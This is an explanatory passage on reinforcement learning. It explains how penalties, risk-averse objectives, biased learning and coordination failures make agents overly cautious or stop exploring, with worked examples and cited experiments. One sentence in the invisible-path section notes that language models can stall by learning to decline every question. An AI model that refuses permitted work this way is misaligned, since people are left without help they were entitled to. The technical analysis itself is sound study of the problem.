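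The same calculation can favour a wasteful sprint. Suppose the robot can sprint the distance in 50 steps, with a penalty of 2.5 per step. Without discounting, the total penalty is 125 for sprinting and 100 for walking. With discounting, the total penalty for waiting 200 steps and then sprinting is 13.2, slightly less than the 14.0 for waiting and then walking.

This depends on the reward arriving at a fixed time. If the robot received its reward on arrival, waiting would shrink the reward as well as the penalties. The robot would then do best to start immediately if the trip had a positive return, and never to start if the return was negative.

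Rudin and colleagues wanted the robot to use all the available time or wait at the target, and they note that real energy use should not be discounted. They therefore added a small penalty for every step at which the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target. Before this change, the robot waited because discounting made later penalties count for less. It would have waited even if it had been certain to succeed, though the waiting could have looked like hesitation.

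## Caution from large penalties and caution from risk aversion

A car trained with a large penalty for crashing may stay parked because that maximises its average return. Another car may stay parked even though driving has a higher average return, because its objective or learning rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The second car is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a surer outcome to a gamble with an equal or higher average. The two cars can behave identically but need different fixes. If the designer changes the rewards so that driving has the higher average return, the first car will drive, but the second may still stay parked.

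### One gamble, two reasons to decline

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 5 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The gamble's average reward is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, so an agent that maximises its average return takes the gamble. An agent that judges each option by its worst 10% of outcomes compares −20 with 1 and takes the sure reward.

If the loss rises to 40, the gamble's average falls to 0.5 and both agents take the sure reward, so this choice no longer distinguishes them. The first agent declines only because the gamble's average is now lower than the sure reward. It would gamble at any loss below 35, whereas the second would decline however small the loss was.

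One way to distinguish caution caused by large penalties from caution caused by risk aversion is to raise the gamble's prize without changing its worst outcome. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning the prize and a 10% chance of losing 40. With a prize of 6, the gamble's average reward is 1.4, so an agent that maximises its average reward gambles. An agent that considers only the worst outcome compares −40 with 1 and refuses, however large the prize is. Milder risk aversion only delays the switch to gambling. An agent that maximises its average reward starts to gamble when the prize passes 5.56, while a mildly risk-averse agent needs a larger prize.

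A late switch can also come from a wrong estimate of the odds. An agent that maximises its average reward but puts the chance of losing at 20% will refuse the gamble until the prize reaches 11.25. Penalties early in training can cause errors like this. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that came to overestimate the danger in every state. The designer can distinguish a wrong estimate from risk aversion by making the agent take the gamble thousands of times. A wrong estimate should approach the true odds, but a risk-averse agent will still require a larger prize. Without that experience, an agent may abandon a good gamble after a single loss and never correct its estimate.

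### Objectives that penalise risk

The oldest way to make an agent risk-averse is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average return:

E[G] − λ Var(G)

E is the average, and λ sets the strength of the aversion. The two outcomes of the gamble with a loss of 20 are 25 apart, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 25² = 56.25. With λ at 0.05, the gamble scores 2.5 − 2.8 = −0.3, so the agent takes the sure reward. The agent gambles only if λ is below about 0.027.

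Mahajan and Seymour point out that variance counts good surprises as risk along with bad ones. Suppose a different gamble pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 26 with probability 0.1. It never pays less than the sure reward of 1, and it averages 3.5. But its outcomes are also 25 apart, so its variance is 56.25, and an agent with λ at 0.05 scores it at only 0.7 and turns it down.

The exponential objective, also known as the entropic risk measure, avoids this mistake:

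−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

A positive β makes the agent risk-averse, and a larger β makes it more so. For a small β, the score is close to the average minus β/2 times the variance. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the opposite sign for β. But an option that is never worse than another never scores lower. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) includes this property in its definition of the measure. The agent therefore accepts the gamble that pays 1 or 26. With β at 0.1, the original gamble scores −2.5 and the agent declines it. It would accept if β were below about 0.041.

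Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, ignores good outcomes more completely. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR(G) = E[G | G ≤ q]

The cut-off q is the return that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. When a single outcome spans the cut-off, only the part of its probability needed to make up α counts. For example, the worst 20% of the gamble's outcomes are half losses and half wins, so their average is −7.5. For any α of at least 0.1, the gamble's CVaR is 5 − 2.5/α, which exceeds 1 only when α is above 0.625. An agent that averages over the worst half of outcomes (α = 0.5) therefore still declines the gamble.

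Over a series of decisions, the agent's choices also depend on when it applies the measure. A precommitted agent applies it once, to the total return, while a nested agent applies it again at every step. If the gamble comes up 100 times, always taking the sure reward earns 100. Always gambling earns an average of 250 overall and about 112 in the worst 10% of series, because wins offset losses even in a bad series. The precommitted agent therefore prefers 100 gambles to 100 sure rewards. The nested agent assumes the worst 10% each time, scores the series at −2,000 and never gambles. In other tasks, the precommitted agent can be the more cautious one. Mahajan and Seymour cite early results showing this within a single trial of a balloon-inflating task.

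Pessimistic Q-learning, which Gaskett proposed in 2003, changes how the agent values the state it will reach next. Instead of assuming the best next action, the agent mixes the best with the worst:

V(s′) = (1 − w) max Q(s′, a′) + w min Q(s′, a′)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. This agent's caution comes from doubt about its own later choices, so it still takes the original gamble, which leaves it nothing further to choose. Its estimate of the gamble settles around 2.5. Now suppose the gamble is replaced by a room with two buttons, one worth 5 and the other −20, and that nothing happens by chance. Ordinary Q-learning values the room at 5, since the agent can press the good button. This agent values it at 2.5 when w is 0.1 and at 0 when w is 0.2, so in the second case it takes the sure reward instead. The switch comes at w = 0.16.

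Pessimism also lowers the value of places far from a penalty. In the three-square corridor, with a penalty of 1 at the bottom end, a w of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the step into the bottom square is worth −0.66 instead of 0, and even the top square has a value of −0.43.

A related approach guards against errors in the agent's model of the world. The designer gives a range of plausible odds, and the agent plans for the least favourable. If the chance of losing 20 could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the agent assumes 20%, calculates an average of 0 and declines. It would decline even if the true chance were 5%, which would give the gamble an average of 3.75.

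### Learning more from bad surprises

An agent can become risk-averse without any measure of risk in its objective. Mihatsch and Neuneier showed in 2002 that it is enough for the agent to use a higher learning rate for negative prediction errors, which occur when outcomes are worse than expected, than for positive ones.

With a single rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 2.5, a win raises the estimate by 0.25 and a loss lowers it by 2.25. Nine wins roughly cancel one loss, so the estimate stays around the true average. If the rate for bad surprises is 0.2, a loss lowers the estimate by 4.5 and the nine wins no longer make up for it. The estimate drifts down until the two effects balance at a value V:

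0.9 × 0.1 × (5 − V) = 0.1 × 0.2 × (V + 20)

This gives V = 0.45, which is below the sure reward of 1, so the agent declines a gamble that is worth 2.5 on average. The sure reward produces no surprises once the agent has learned it, so its estimate stays at 1. The agent prefers the sure reward once the rate for bad surprises is more than about 1.7 times the rate for good ones.

People may learn in a similar way. Mahajan and Seymour describe an experiment by Niv and colleagues in which volunteers learned the values of pictures whose payoffs had the same average but varied by different amounts. A model with two learning rates fitted their choices better than one with a single rate, and volunteers who learned more from bad surprises avoided the variable pictures more.

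The size of the penalty and the ratio of the learning rates both lower the agent's estimate of a gamble's value, so an observer needs to see the agent's estimates, not just its choices, to tell the two causes apart. If the agent's estimate is 0.45 for a gamble that has returned an average reward of 2.5 over thousands of plays, the gap suggests that the cause is the learning rule or the objective rather than the size of the penalty.

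### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* has an example in which an agent looks risk-averse but is maximising its average return. The agent walks across a grid four squares high and twelve wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent picks a random action 10% of the time.

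Q-learning learns the shortest path, which takes 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff. SARSA learns a path along the top of the grid, which takes 17. The paths differ because SARSA's estimates include the agent's future slips and Q-learning's do not. On average, SARSA values the next state at

(1 − ε) max Q(s′, a′) + ε × (average of Q(s′, a′) over all actions)

where ε is the chance of a random action. The formula resembles the one for pessimistic Q-learning, with the average action in place of the worst one. But SARSA's doubt about its later choices is accurate, because the agent does slip at that rate.

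One in four random actions moves the agent toward the cliff, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling from each square on the edge. Walking past all ten squares once leads to a fall about 22% of the time. These falls lower the agent's reward by at least 22 points on average, while the longer path lowers it by only 4, so the longer path is better for an agent that slips this often. Sutton and Barto found that Q-learning collected less reward than SARSA during training because it correctly learned the shortest path but kept falling from it.

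SARSA's caution should therefore disappear along with the slips. If the designer gradually reduces the random actions to zero while the agent keeps learning, both methods end up on the 13-step path. If the designer stops the random actions and the learning at the same time, the SARSA agent keeps taking the detour even though it no longer slips. A CVaR agent, by contrast, might take the detour even when the path along the edge had the higher average return, if falls happened by chance, say because of wind.

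### Training on only the worst episodes

The usual way to train an agent on CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst few per cent and adjust the policy to improve on those. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this can prevent the agent from learning anything, a problem they call blindness to success.

In this method, each episode's influence on the policy is proportional to the gap between its return and the cut-off for the worst fraction. If all the episodes kept have the same return, every gap is 0 and the policy doesn't change. This could happen with the gamble. Suppose the agent gambles in 80% of episodes and takes the sure reward in the rest. It loses 20 in about 8% of episodes, so if training keeps only the worst 5% of a large batch, all of them have a return of −20. The agent then continues to gamble just as often,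 although the sure reward is better under its objective.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a maze with a short path and a long one. Reaching the target earned 16 points, and each step deducted 1 point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path took 32 points on average but could take far more. The short path had the higher average return, but the long path had the better CVaR for the worst 5% of episodes.

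The standard method learned neither path. At one point in training, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, so they all returned −32. The agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these successes were never among the worst 5%, so they never influenced the policy.

A theorem in the same paper shows how hard it is to escape. If a fraction b of episodes tie for the worst return and training keeps the worst fraction α of N episodes, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

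n × exp(−2N(b − α)²)

If each step uses 400 episodes, 25% of them tie, and training uses only the worst 5%, the chance of escaping within a million steps is below one in 10 million. Larger batches reduce it further. Starting from a policy already trained to maximise the average did not help either, because that policy favoured the short path.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Training starts with all the episodes and narrows steadily to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training, so successful episodes influence the policy early on. Meanwhile, a separate program makes harsh conditions more common, here by sending more guards and raising their charges. The agent therefore sees successful behaviour tested under bad luck. Neither part worked alone. With only gradual narrowing, the agent learned the short path, and with only harsher conditions, it did not learn from its successes.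 With both, it learned the long path.

In a second test, a car had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds without a collision. The driver ahead braked hard in about 4% of episodes, and training aimed to improve the worst 1% of episodes. The combined method cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents that occurred when training maximised the average. The standard CVaR method kept too far back and had a worse CVaR than the agent trained on the average.

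The third test involved renting servers to handle requests from users, with occasional surges. The standard CVaR method rented eight servers at all times. The combined method rented five and added more when a surge came. It spent less money and had better results in the worst cases, even though keeping three extra servers looked more cautious. These results come from simulations, where the designer can choose the conditions. The combined method needs at least some of that control, which a designer training a robot outdoors may not have.

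### What safety costs in learning speed

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) use simulations to demonstrate a tension between avoiding harm and learning quickly, which they call the safety-efficiency trade-off. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that this trade-off may be fundamental, citing two theoretical papers. One of those papers proves a trade-off, but it concerns risk-seeking as well as risk aversion.

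Fei and colleagues studied agents with the exponential objective. They measured regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. For episodes of H steps and T steps of training in all, they proved that in the worst case any learning method has a regret of at least roughly

(exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β| × √(T log T)

When |β| is 0.1, the first factor is about 17 for 20-step episodes and about 1,470 for 100-step episodes. As β approaches 0 and the agent becomes risk-neutral, the factor approaches 10 and 50 respectively. The increase due to risk sensitivity therefore grows very quickly with episode length.

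The bound depends on the size of β and not on its sign, so it is the same for an agent that seeks risk as for one that avoids it equally strongly. Both agents' objectives depend heavily on rare outcomes, which take a long time to measure. Fei and colleagues' methods give a more risk-averse agent a larger bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, to make up for its greater uncertainty. An agent can therefore explore boldly while learning even if its final preferences are cautious.

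Later work makes it clearer that timid exploration is not the cause. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gives the agent a simulator in which it can try any action in any state as often as it likes. The minimum number of samples it needs still grows in the worst case with exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). With γ at 0.99, raising |β| from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies that minimum by about 5,500. The best proven upper limit on the samples an actual method needs used to grow with the square of that exponential. Bahrami and colleagues have since proved a far lower limit for the same method, and its exponential part matches the minimum.

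The other paper that Mahajan and Seymour cite concerns agents with a limit on harm, which maximise reward while keeping the average of a separate cost, such as collisions, within a set limit. If the gamble's loss of 20 is treated as a cost and the limit is an average of 1 per decision, the agent can gamble half the time, because the gamble's average cost is 2. With a fixed penalty instead, the agent should always gamble if each unit of cost subtracts less than 1.75 from the reward, and never gamble if it subtracts more.

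Designers often train these agents by raising the penalty when the agent exceeds its limit and lowering it when the agent stays within it. In the example, the penalty can then swing around 1.75, and the agent's behaviour can swing with it. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) reports such swings in a simulated walker with a limit on its height. The walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which kept within the limit but abandoned the task. If training had stopped while it was lying down, the walker would have looked paralysed by its penalties. The new method in *ReLOAD* damped the swings, and the walker learned to move forward on its knees.

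Mahajan and Seymour cite *ReLOAD*, by Moskovitz and colleagues, as showing that stricter limits inevitably slow the learning of rewards, but its main theorems are about whether training settles on a final policy. *ReLOAD* also argues that very strict limits seldom make training oscillate, because the cost then dominates the reward throughout.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives better support. It proves that an agent needs more samples when the policy it finds must never exceed its limit on average cost. The minimum number of samples grows with 1/ζ², where the safety margin ζ is the gap between the limit and the average cost of the safest possible policy. If the limit is 10 and the safest policy has an average cost of 8, ζ is 2. Tightening the limit to 9 halves ζ, which makes the minimum four times as large.

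*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that an agent allowed to exceed its limit by a small amount ε needs about as many training episodes as an agent with no limit. If the agent may not exceed the limit, the number of episodes that the paper proves sufficient grows by a factor of H²/ζ², which is 100 for episodes of H = 100 steps and a margin of ζ = 10. Both results apply to the policy that the agent has when training ends. The agent may exceed the limit while it learns, so a robot trained this way could do damage during training.

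## How penalties stop an agent from exploring

Doing nothing is sometimes the best policy under a reward function, as it is when a car crashes too often to be worth driving. But an agent can also give up on a task when a better policy exists, as the delivery robot does if its collision at the doorway was a fluke.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) use the term "hot stove effect" for the same pattern in people and organisations that repeat what has worked and avoid what has not.

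The gamble between 5 and −20, worth 2.5 on average against a sure reward of 1, shows how it happens. Suppose an agent always takes the option with the higher estimate, has a learning rate of 0.5 and starts with the correct estimates. Its first loss changes its estimate of the gamble to

2.5 + 0.5 × (−20 − 2.5) = −8.75

Even if a few early wins have brought the agent's estimate close to 5, one loss takes it to about −7.5. Either way, the gamble now looks worse than the sure reward, and the agent never takes it again. About 88% of such agents have a loss within their first 20 gambles (1 − 0.9²⁰), and in the long run all of them do. From then on, each one earns 1.5 less per decision than it could.

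Two wins would raise the estimate from −8.75 to −1.9 and then to 1.6, making the gamble look better again. But the agent can't get those wins without gambling. If it had overestimated the gamble instead, it would have kept gambling and corrected the mistake. Denrell and March show that this asymmetry biases learners against both risky and novel options. The agent looks risk-averse, although it maximises its average reward and learns equally fast from good and bad surprises.

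Denrell and March also found that slower learning reduces the bias. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first loss lowers the estimate only from 2.5 to about 2.3, so the agent keeps gambling. But a slow learner also takes longer to abandon a bad option. If the loss were 60 instead of 20, the gamble would be worth −1.5 on average. The fast learner would give it up after about 10 gambles, and the slow one would take five or six times as long.

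Random exploration brings the agent back to the gamble, but slowly. If it picks a random action 10% of the time, it needs about 47 steps to get two wins in a row. It then loses again after about 10 more gambles, so it still spends most of its time on the sure reward.

An agent can underestimate an option even if it keeps sampling it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses a learner that samples an option less after a bad start. The option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average was positive but only one more if it was negative. Its final average is −0.14 in expectation, and about 59% of such learners end up with an average below 0.

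The learner tends to underestimate an option because later samples dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. Suppose the option's true average payoff is 0. If the first two samples average 1, ten more bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more brings it up only to −2/3. The bias grows in proportion to the spread of the payoffs, so it is larger for an option with occasional large penalties. It eventually disappears if the learner keeps sampling. Denrell cites evidence of the effect in people, including research that uses it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

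### The invisible path

A small penalty can stop exploration completely in a longer task, as Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) found in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agents had to cross a grid to a visible goal along an invisible path. An agent that stepped off the path fell and went back to the start. Each episode lasted up to 128 steps, and the path changed only between episodes, so the agent had to find it by trial and error and remember which steps were safe.

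Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. In the penalised version, each step off the path also had a penalty of 1/128, so even 128 falls would have cost no more than the goal was worth. Malegaonkar and colleagues used a standard policy-gradient method to train six kinds of neural network, five of which could remember earlier steps. They ran each one ten times, for 20 million steps. Some agents also received one of two novelty bonuses, called E3B and NovelD. These are the average success rates late in training:

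| Network | No penalty | No penalty, E3B | Penalty | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Without a bonus, the penalty reduced success to zero for every network. The agents had learned not to fall. For the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per episode was 0, and episodes ran to the 128-step limit. The agents still chose almost at random among the actions that kept them on squares they knew to be safe, so a designer who measured exploration by the randomness of their choices would have missed the problem.

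The size of the penalty helps to explain this. An agent that falls 20 times in an episode loses 20/128, or about 0.16, so searching for the path is worthwhile only if the agent reaches the goal in more than 16% of episodes. Even after 20 million steps without the penalty, the networks with memory succeeded only 14% to 20% of the time, and an agent early in training does much worse. It can therefore improve its return by falling less, and the easiest way to do that is to stay on familiar squares.

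Once a penalised agent stops exploring, it has no chance of finding the goal. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that penalised agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps. They call this a failure of sampling, since the agents never experienced the reward and so could not learn from it. Among the agents with a bonus, those whose first success they list reached the goal within 10,000 steps.

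Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall. This is only possible once the agent knows the path, but an agent with a good memory still does much better by searching for it than by staying put. The penalised GatedDeltaNet agents with the E3B bonus fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.05, and reached the goal 58% of the time. Their average return was therefore about 0.5 before discounting and excluding the bonus, compared with 0 for staying put.

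For the network without memory, by contrast, staying put may have been the best option. It succeeded in only 6% of episodes even without the penalty, so searching would have had a negative return if it fell more than eight times per episode.

Exploration can also stall without any penalty. In another version of the task, agents received a reward of 0.1/128 each time they returned to a square they had already visited. An agent that did nothing else could collect a discounted total of at most 0.16, far less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. But the success rate of the networks with memory fell to between 2% and 7%. The small reward had a similar effect to the small penalty because both made familiar squares slightly better than unfamiliar ones in the short run. Language models can stall similarly if they learn to decline every question.

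A comparable penalty did not cause a collapse in another task, where the agent saw an object near the start, walked down a corridor and had to turn towards a matching object at a junction. Each move had a penalty of 1/845, and no network's success rate fell by more than 8 percentage points. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the task having no state where the agent could wait without penalty. However, their appendix describes a "done" action in the same task that the agent could take without penalty.

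The difference may instead come from how easily the agent finds the reward. An agent that turns at random at the junction is right half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average, while the penalties for 20 moves total only about 0.02. This gives it a reason to keep moving before it has learned anything about the objects. On the invisible path, an untrained agent seldom or never reaches the goal.

### Low values everywhere

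Mani and colleagues found a similar problem in a task where the agent could see the danger. The agent had to cross a small island to reach a goal. Entering the water ended the episode with a large penalty, and only the goal gave a positive reward. They trained the agent with DQN, a form of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, and used four versions of the island so that the agent could not memorise a route.

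The agent explored widely at first, but its estimates soon became low for every square, including those far from the water. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until it reached the 100-step limit. The task had no action for staying in place, so this was the closest the agent could get to standing still.

The hot stove effect alone would make the agent avoid only the moves that had led it into the water. In a shared network, those penalties could also lower the estimates for safe squares inland. The agent then had no reason to prefer them and little reason to head for the goal.

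Mani and colleagues fixed this by giving the agent one more input, its distance from the nearest water. The agent learned low values for squares next to the water and high values for squares three steps away. It explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. The agent could already have worked out this distance from its image of the whole grid, but the extra input made the difference between safe and dangerous squares easier to learn.

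In a separate experiment, Mani and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand with 24 joints to turn a pen to a target angle. They used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the average cost. Dropping the pen had a cost of 1 and could happen only once per episode, so a limit of 0.01 allowed roughly one drop per hundred episodes. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also became worse at turning it. At 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and did not move.

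Mani and colleagues call this a local optimum. That is correct if some policy can turn the pen while dropping it in fewer than 1% of episodes, but if no policy can, keeping still may be the best policy under the limit. They used a limit of 0.1 in their main experiments with the hand because stricter limits made the agents too cautious to learn.

### Primacy bias

Mani and colleagues attribute this excessive caution partly to primacy bias. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. To demonstrate it, they let a simulated four-legged robot take 100 steps and updated its networks 100,000 times on that sample. They then resumed normal training, but the robot had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

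In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the agent's later experience caused its poor performance. They trained an agent with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly, and gave its recorded experience to a new agent. The new agent learned quickly, so the records contained enough information to learn the task, and the first agent had failed to use it.

The invisible-path agents had a different problem. Their records contained no successes, so a new agent could not have learned from them how to reach the goal. The usefulness of the greedy gambler's records would depend on when it first lost. If it had won several times before then, a new agent that averaged all the recorded results might value the gamble correctly, but if it lost on its first try, the records would contain only that loss.

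The agent on the island may have had both problems. It soon stopped visiting most squares, so it gained little new experience. But its estimates were also too low for safe squares it had already visited, and a more convenient input was enough to correct them. Giving its records to a new agent would help show which problem mattered more.

Nikishin and colleagues treated primacy bias by resetting the last layers of the agent's network, or sometimes the whole network, at regular intervals, while keeping its recorded experience. On 26 Atari games, the resets raised the average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of results, from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated control tasks, they raised the scores of two algorithms by about a third.

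Resets are more dangerous when mistakes have serious consequences. When Mani and colleagues reset a DQN agent to make it less cautious, it failed far more often during training and its performance did not improve much. A reset removes accurate estimates of danger along with exaggerated ones, and the agent has to relearn the accurate ones.

### The climbing game

In the gamble, the agent gives up because of bad luck. A team of agents can fail to find its best policy even when nothing in the task depends on luck, because each agent's results depend on what the others are doing. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), studied this in small games for two agents. In one of them, the climbing game, each agent chooses one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the same reward. These are the payoffs as given in *Benchmarking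 Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), with the actions renamed:

| | B picks high | B picks middle | B picks low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A picks high** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A picks middle** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A picks low** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best result is 11, which the agents get when both pick high. But early in training, B picks at random, so A's average reward for picking high is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3. Its average is −7.7 for middle and 3.7 for low. B also gets its best average from low while A picks at random, so both agents move towards low, which earns them 5.

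If A keeps picking low, B can raise the reward to 6 by switching to middle. A can then raise it to 7 by also switching to middle. But the agents can't improve further by switching one at a time, because if either then switches to high, the reward drops to −30.

Continued exploration can stop the agents even earlier. Suppose B has settled on middle but both agents still pick at random 10% of the time. A averages 5.8 from low but only 5.5 from middle, because B occasionally picks high by accident. A therefore stays with low, and the team's usual reward is 6.

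A larger penalty makes the best result harder to reach. Suppose B picks high with probability p and splits its other choices evenly between middle and low. High is better than low for A when

11p − 15(1 − p) > 5.5(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed about 65%. If the penalty were 10 instead of 30, B would have to pick high at least 49% of the time, and if it were 100, at least 83%. Without any penalty, the threshold would be 33%. In other words, A has a reason to pick high only if B already does so often enough, and B is in a similar position.

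Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. Each agent judges an action by its average result across whatever the partner does, when it should judge the action by its result with a partner that cooperates. The problem also occurs in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, where the agents can earn 10 in two ways but incur a penalty if they choose different ones. They can also earn 2 from a safe option. If the partner picks at random, the safe option has the best average once the penalty exceeds 8.

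More information during training does not necessarily help. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two policy-gradient methods in the climbing game, one in which each agent learned the values of its own actions separately and one in which the agents trained with a shared estimate of the value of their joint actions. Both methods settled on the safe third action. The shared estimate reflected that high was best when both agents picked it, but each agent still updated its own policy according to how its partner was behaving at the time.

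The problem remains a standard test for new algorithms. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game and notes that many methods settle for safer choices to avoid the penalty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes another game with three stable outcomes, worth 10, 6 and 4. Agents that always pick the action with the highest average reward against a partner exploring at random end up with the outcome worth 4.

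*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on coordination tasks in which agents saw only part of the situation and received penalties for incompatible actions. Existing methods succeeded in 10% to 25% of cases. A new method, which lets each agent consider how its possible actions fit with those of the others, succeeded in 80% to 95%.

However, the penalties may not be the main cause of the low success rates. Gupta and colleagues also point out that agents that choose independently can struggle to coordinate even without a penalty. If exactly two of five drones must climb, and each climbs with the same probability, they succeed at most 35% of the time.

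Penalties can also help a team. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents for a cooperative cooking game and penalised them in selected states. It then paired agents that had not trained together. These pairs scored lowest when the agents had trained without penalties and higher when the penalties were moderate, but very large penalties lowered their scores again.

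One way to solve the climbing game is to have the agents give less weight to bad results, which may be due to the partner's exploration. For example, an optimistic agent could judge each action by the best reward it has ever produced. Agent A would then rate high at 11, middle at 7 and low at 6, and both agents would pick high. Claus and Boutilier proposed optimistic forms of exploration and found that these made the best outcome more likely.

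*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applied the same principle to neural networks. In a 25-round version of the climbing game, its optimistic method earned 275, the maximum of 11 per round. The other methods in the comparison earned 150 or 175, which is 6 or 7 per round.

Optimism works here because the partner can learn to stop causing the bad results, but it is a mistake when the bad results come from chance. An agent that judged the gamble by its best result would rate it at 5 and keep taking it even if the possible loss were 1,000.

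### Comparing the remedies

A single agent that has stopped exploring needs either an incentive to try unfamiliar actions or a better way to tell which ones are dangerous. Novelty bonuses provide that incentive, and they worked well on the invisible path. Under the penalty, the five networks with memory recovered most or all of the success they had with the same bonus and no penalty. The network without memory did not benefit because it could find safe steps but not remember them.

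Over training, the E3B bonus averaged 2.6 times the fall penalty per step, and the NovelD bonus averaged only 0.3 times the penalty. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus does not have to outweigh the penalty to restart exploration. But an agent receives the NovelD bonus only on its first visit to a position in an episode, so the average includes many steps with no bonus. If the agent received it on one step in ten, each bonus would be about three times the penalty. The NovelD bonus may therefore have outweighed the penalty on the steps where the agent received it.

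Novelty bonuses also have drawbacks. They can change which policy is best, because they lack the potential-based form that would prevent this. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded agents directly for progress along the path, adding E3B lowered the average success rate of the networks with memory from 49% to 39%. In a small test with one run for each of two networks, roughly tripling the E3B bonus reduced success to zero.

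Another drawback is that the agent has to make mistakes to learn. With a bonus, the penalised GRU and GatedDeltaNet agents fell between 6 and 14 times per episode. Falls are harmless in a simulated grid but could damage a real robot.

Safety information can reduce these mistakes. On the island, Mani and colleagues gave the agent its true distance from danger, which a designer often does not know. They therefore developed a method that learns a similar measure during training. After each episode, it labels every state the agent visited with the number of steps left before a failure, or as safe if no failure followed. A second network learns from these labels to predict how far the agent is from danger, and the agent receives the prediction as an extra input.

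This improved both safety and performance in several simulated tasks. These are the results of adding it to two constrained training methods, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Score for turning the pen | Pens dropped during training | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 6,667 | 9% |
| CPO with safety information | 7,176 | 4,797 | 47% |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 5,752 | 22% |
| CRPO with safety information | 8,800 | 4,626 | 53% |

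The driving results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for CPO with safety information. The method also needs failures to learn from, and the agents still dropped thousands of pens. Mani and colleagues add that it handles distant dangers poorly. For example, it may rate the entrance to a long one-way track as safe because the disaster at the end is many steps away.

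The safety information helps when an agent wrongly treats safe places as dangerous, as on the island, but it gives the agent no direct incentive to explore. On the invisible path, the agents had already learned which squares were safe and stayed on them. They needed an incentive to leave, and a prediction of danger based on their past falls might have made them even less likely to do so.

A third option is to start with a small penalty and raise it gradually. Designers of legged robots sometimes do this with penalties for jerky movements or high torque, so that the robot learns to walk before it has to walk smoothly. Knox and colleagues proposed the same approach for crash penalties in self-driving cars.

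Malegaonkar and colleagues did not test a rising penalty, but their results suggest it could help. After training without a penalty or a bonus, the GatedDeltaNet agents reached the goal 17% of the time. If the designer then introduced the penalty of 1/128 per fall, searching would still be worthwhile as long as the agents fell fewer than about 22 times per episode. By then the agents would also have experienced the reward for reaching the goal, so they would lose by staying put.

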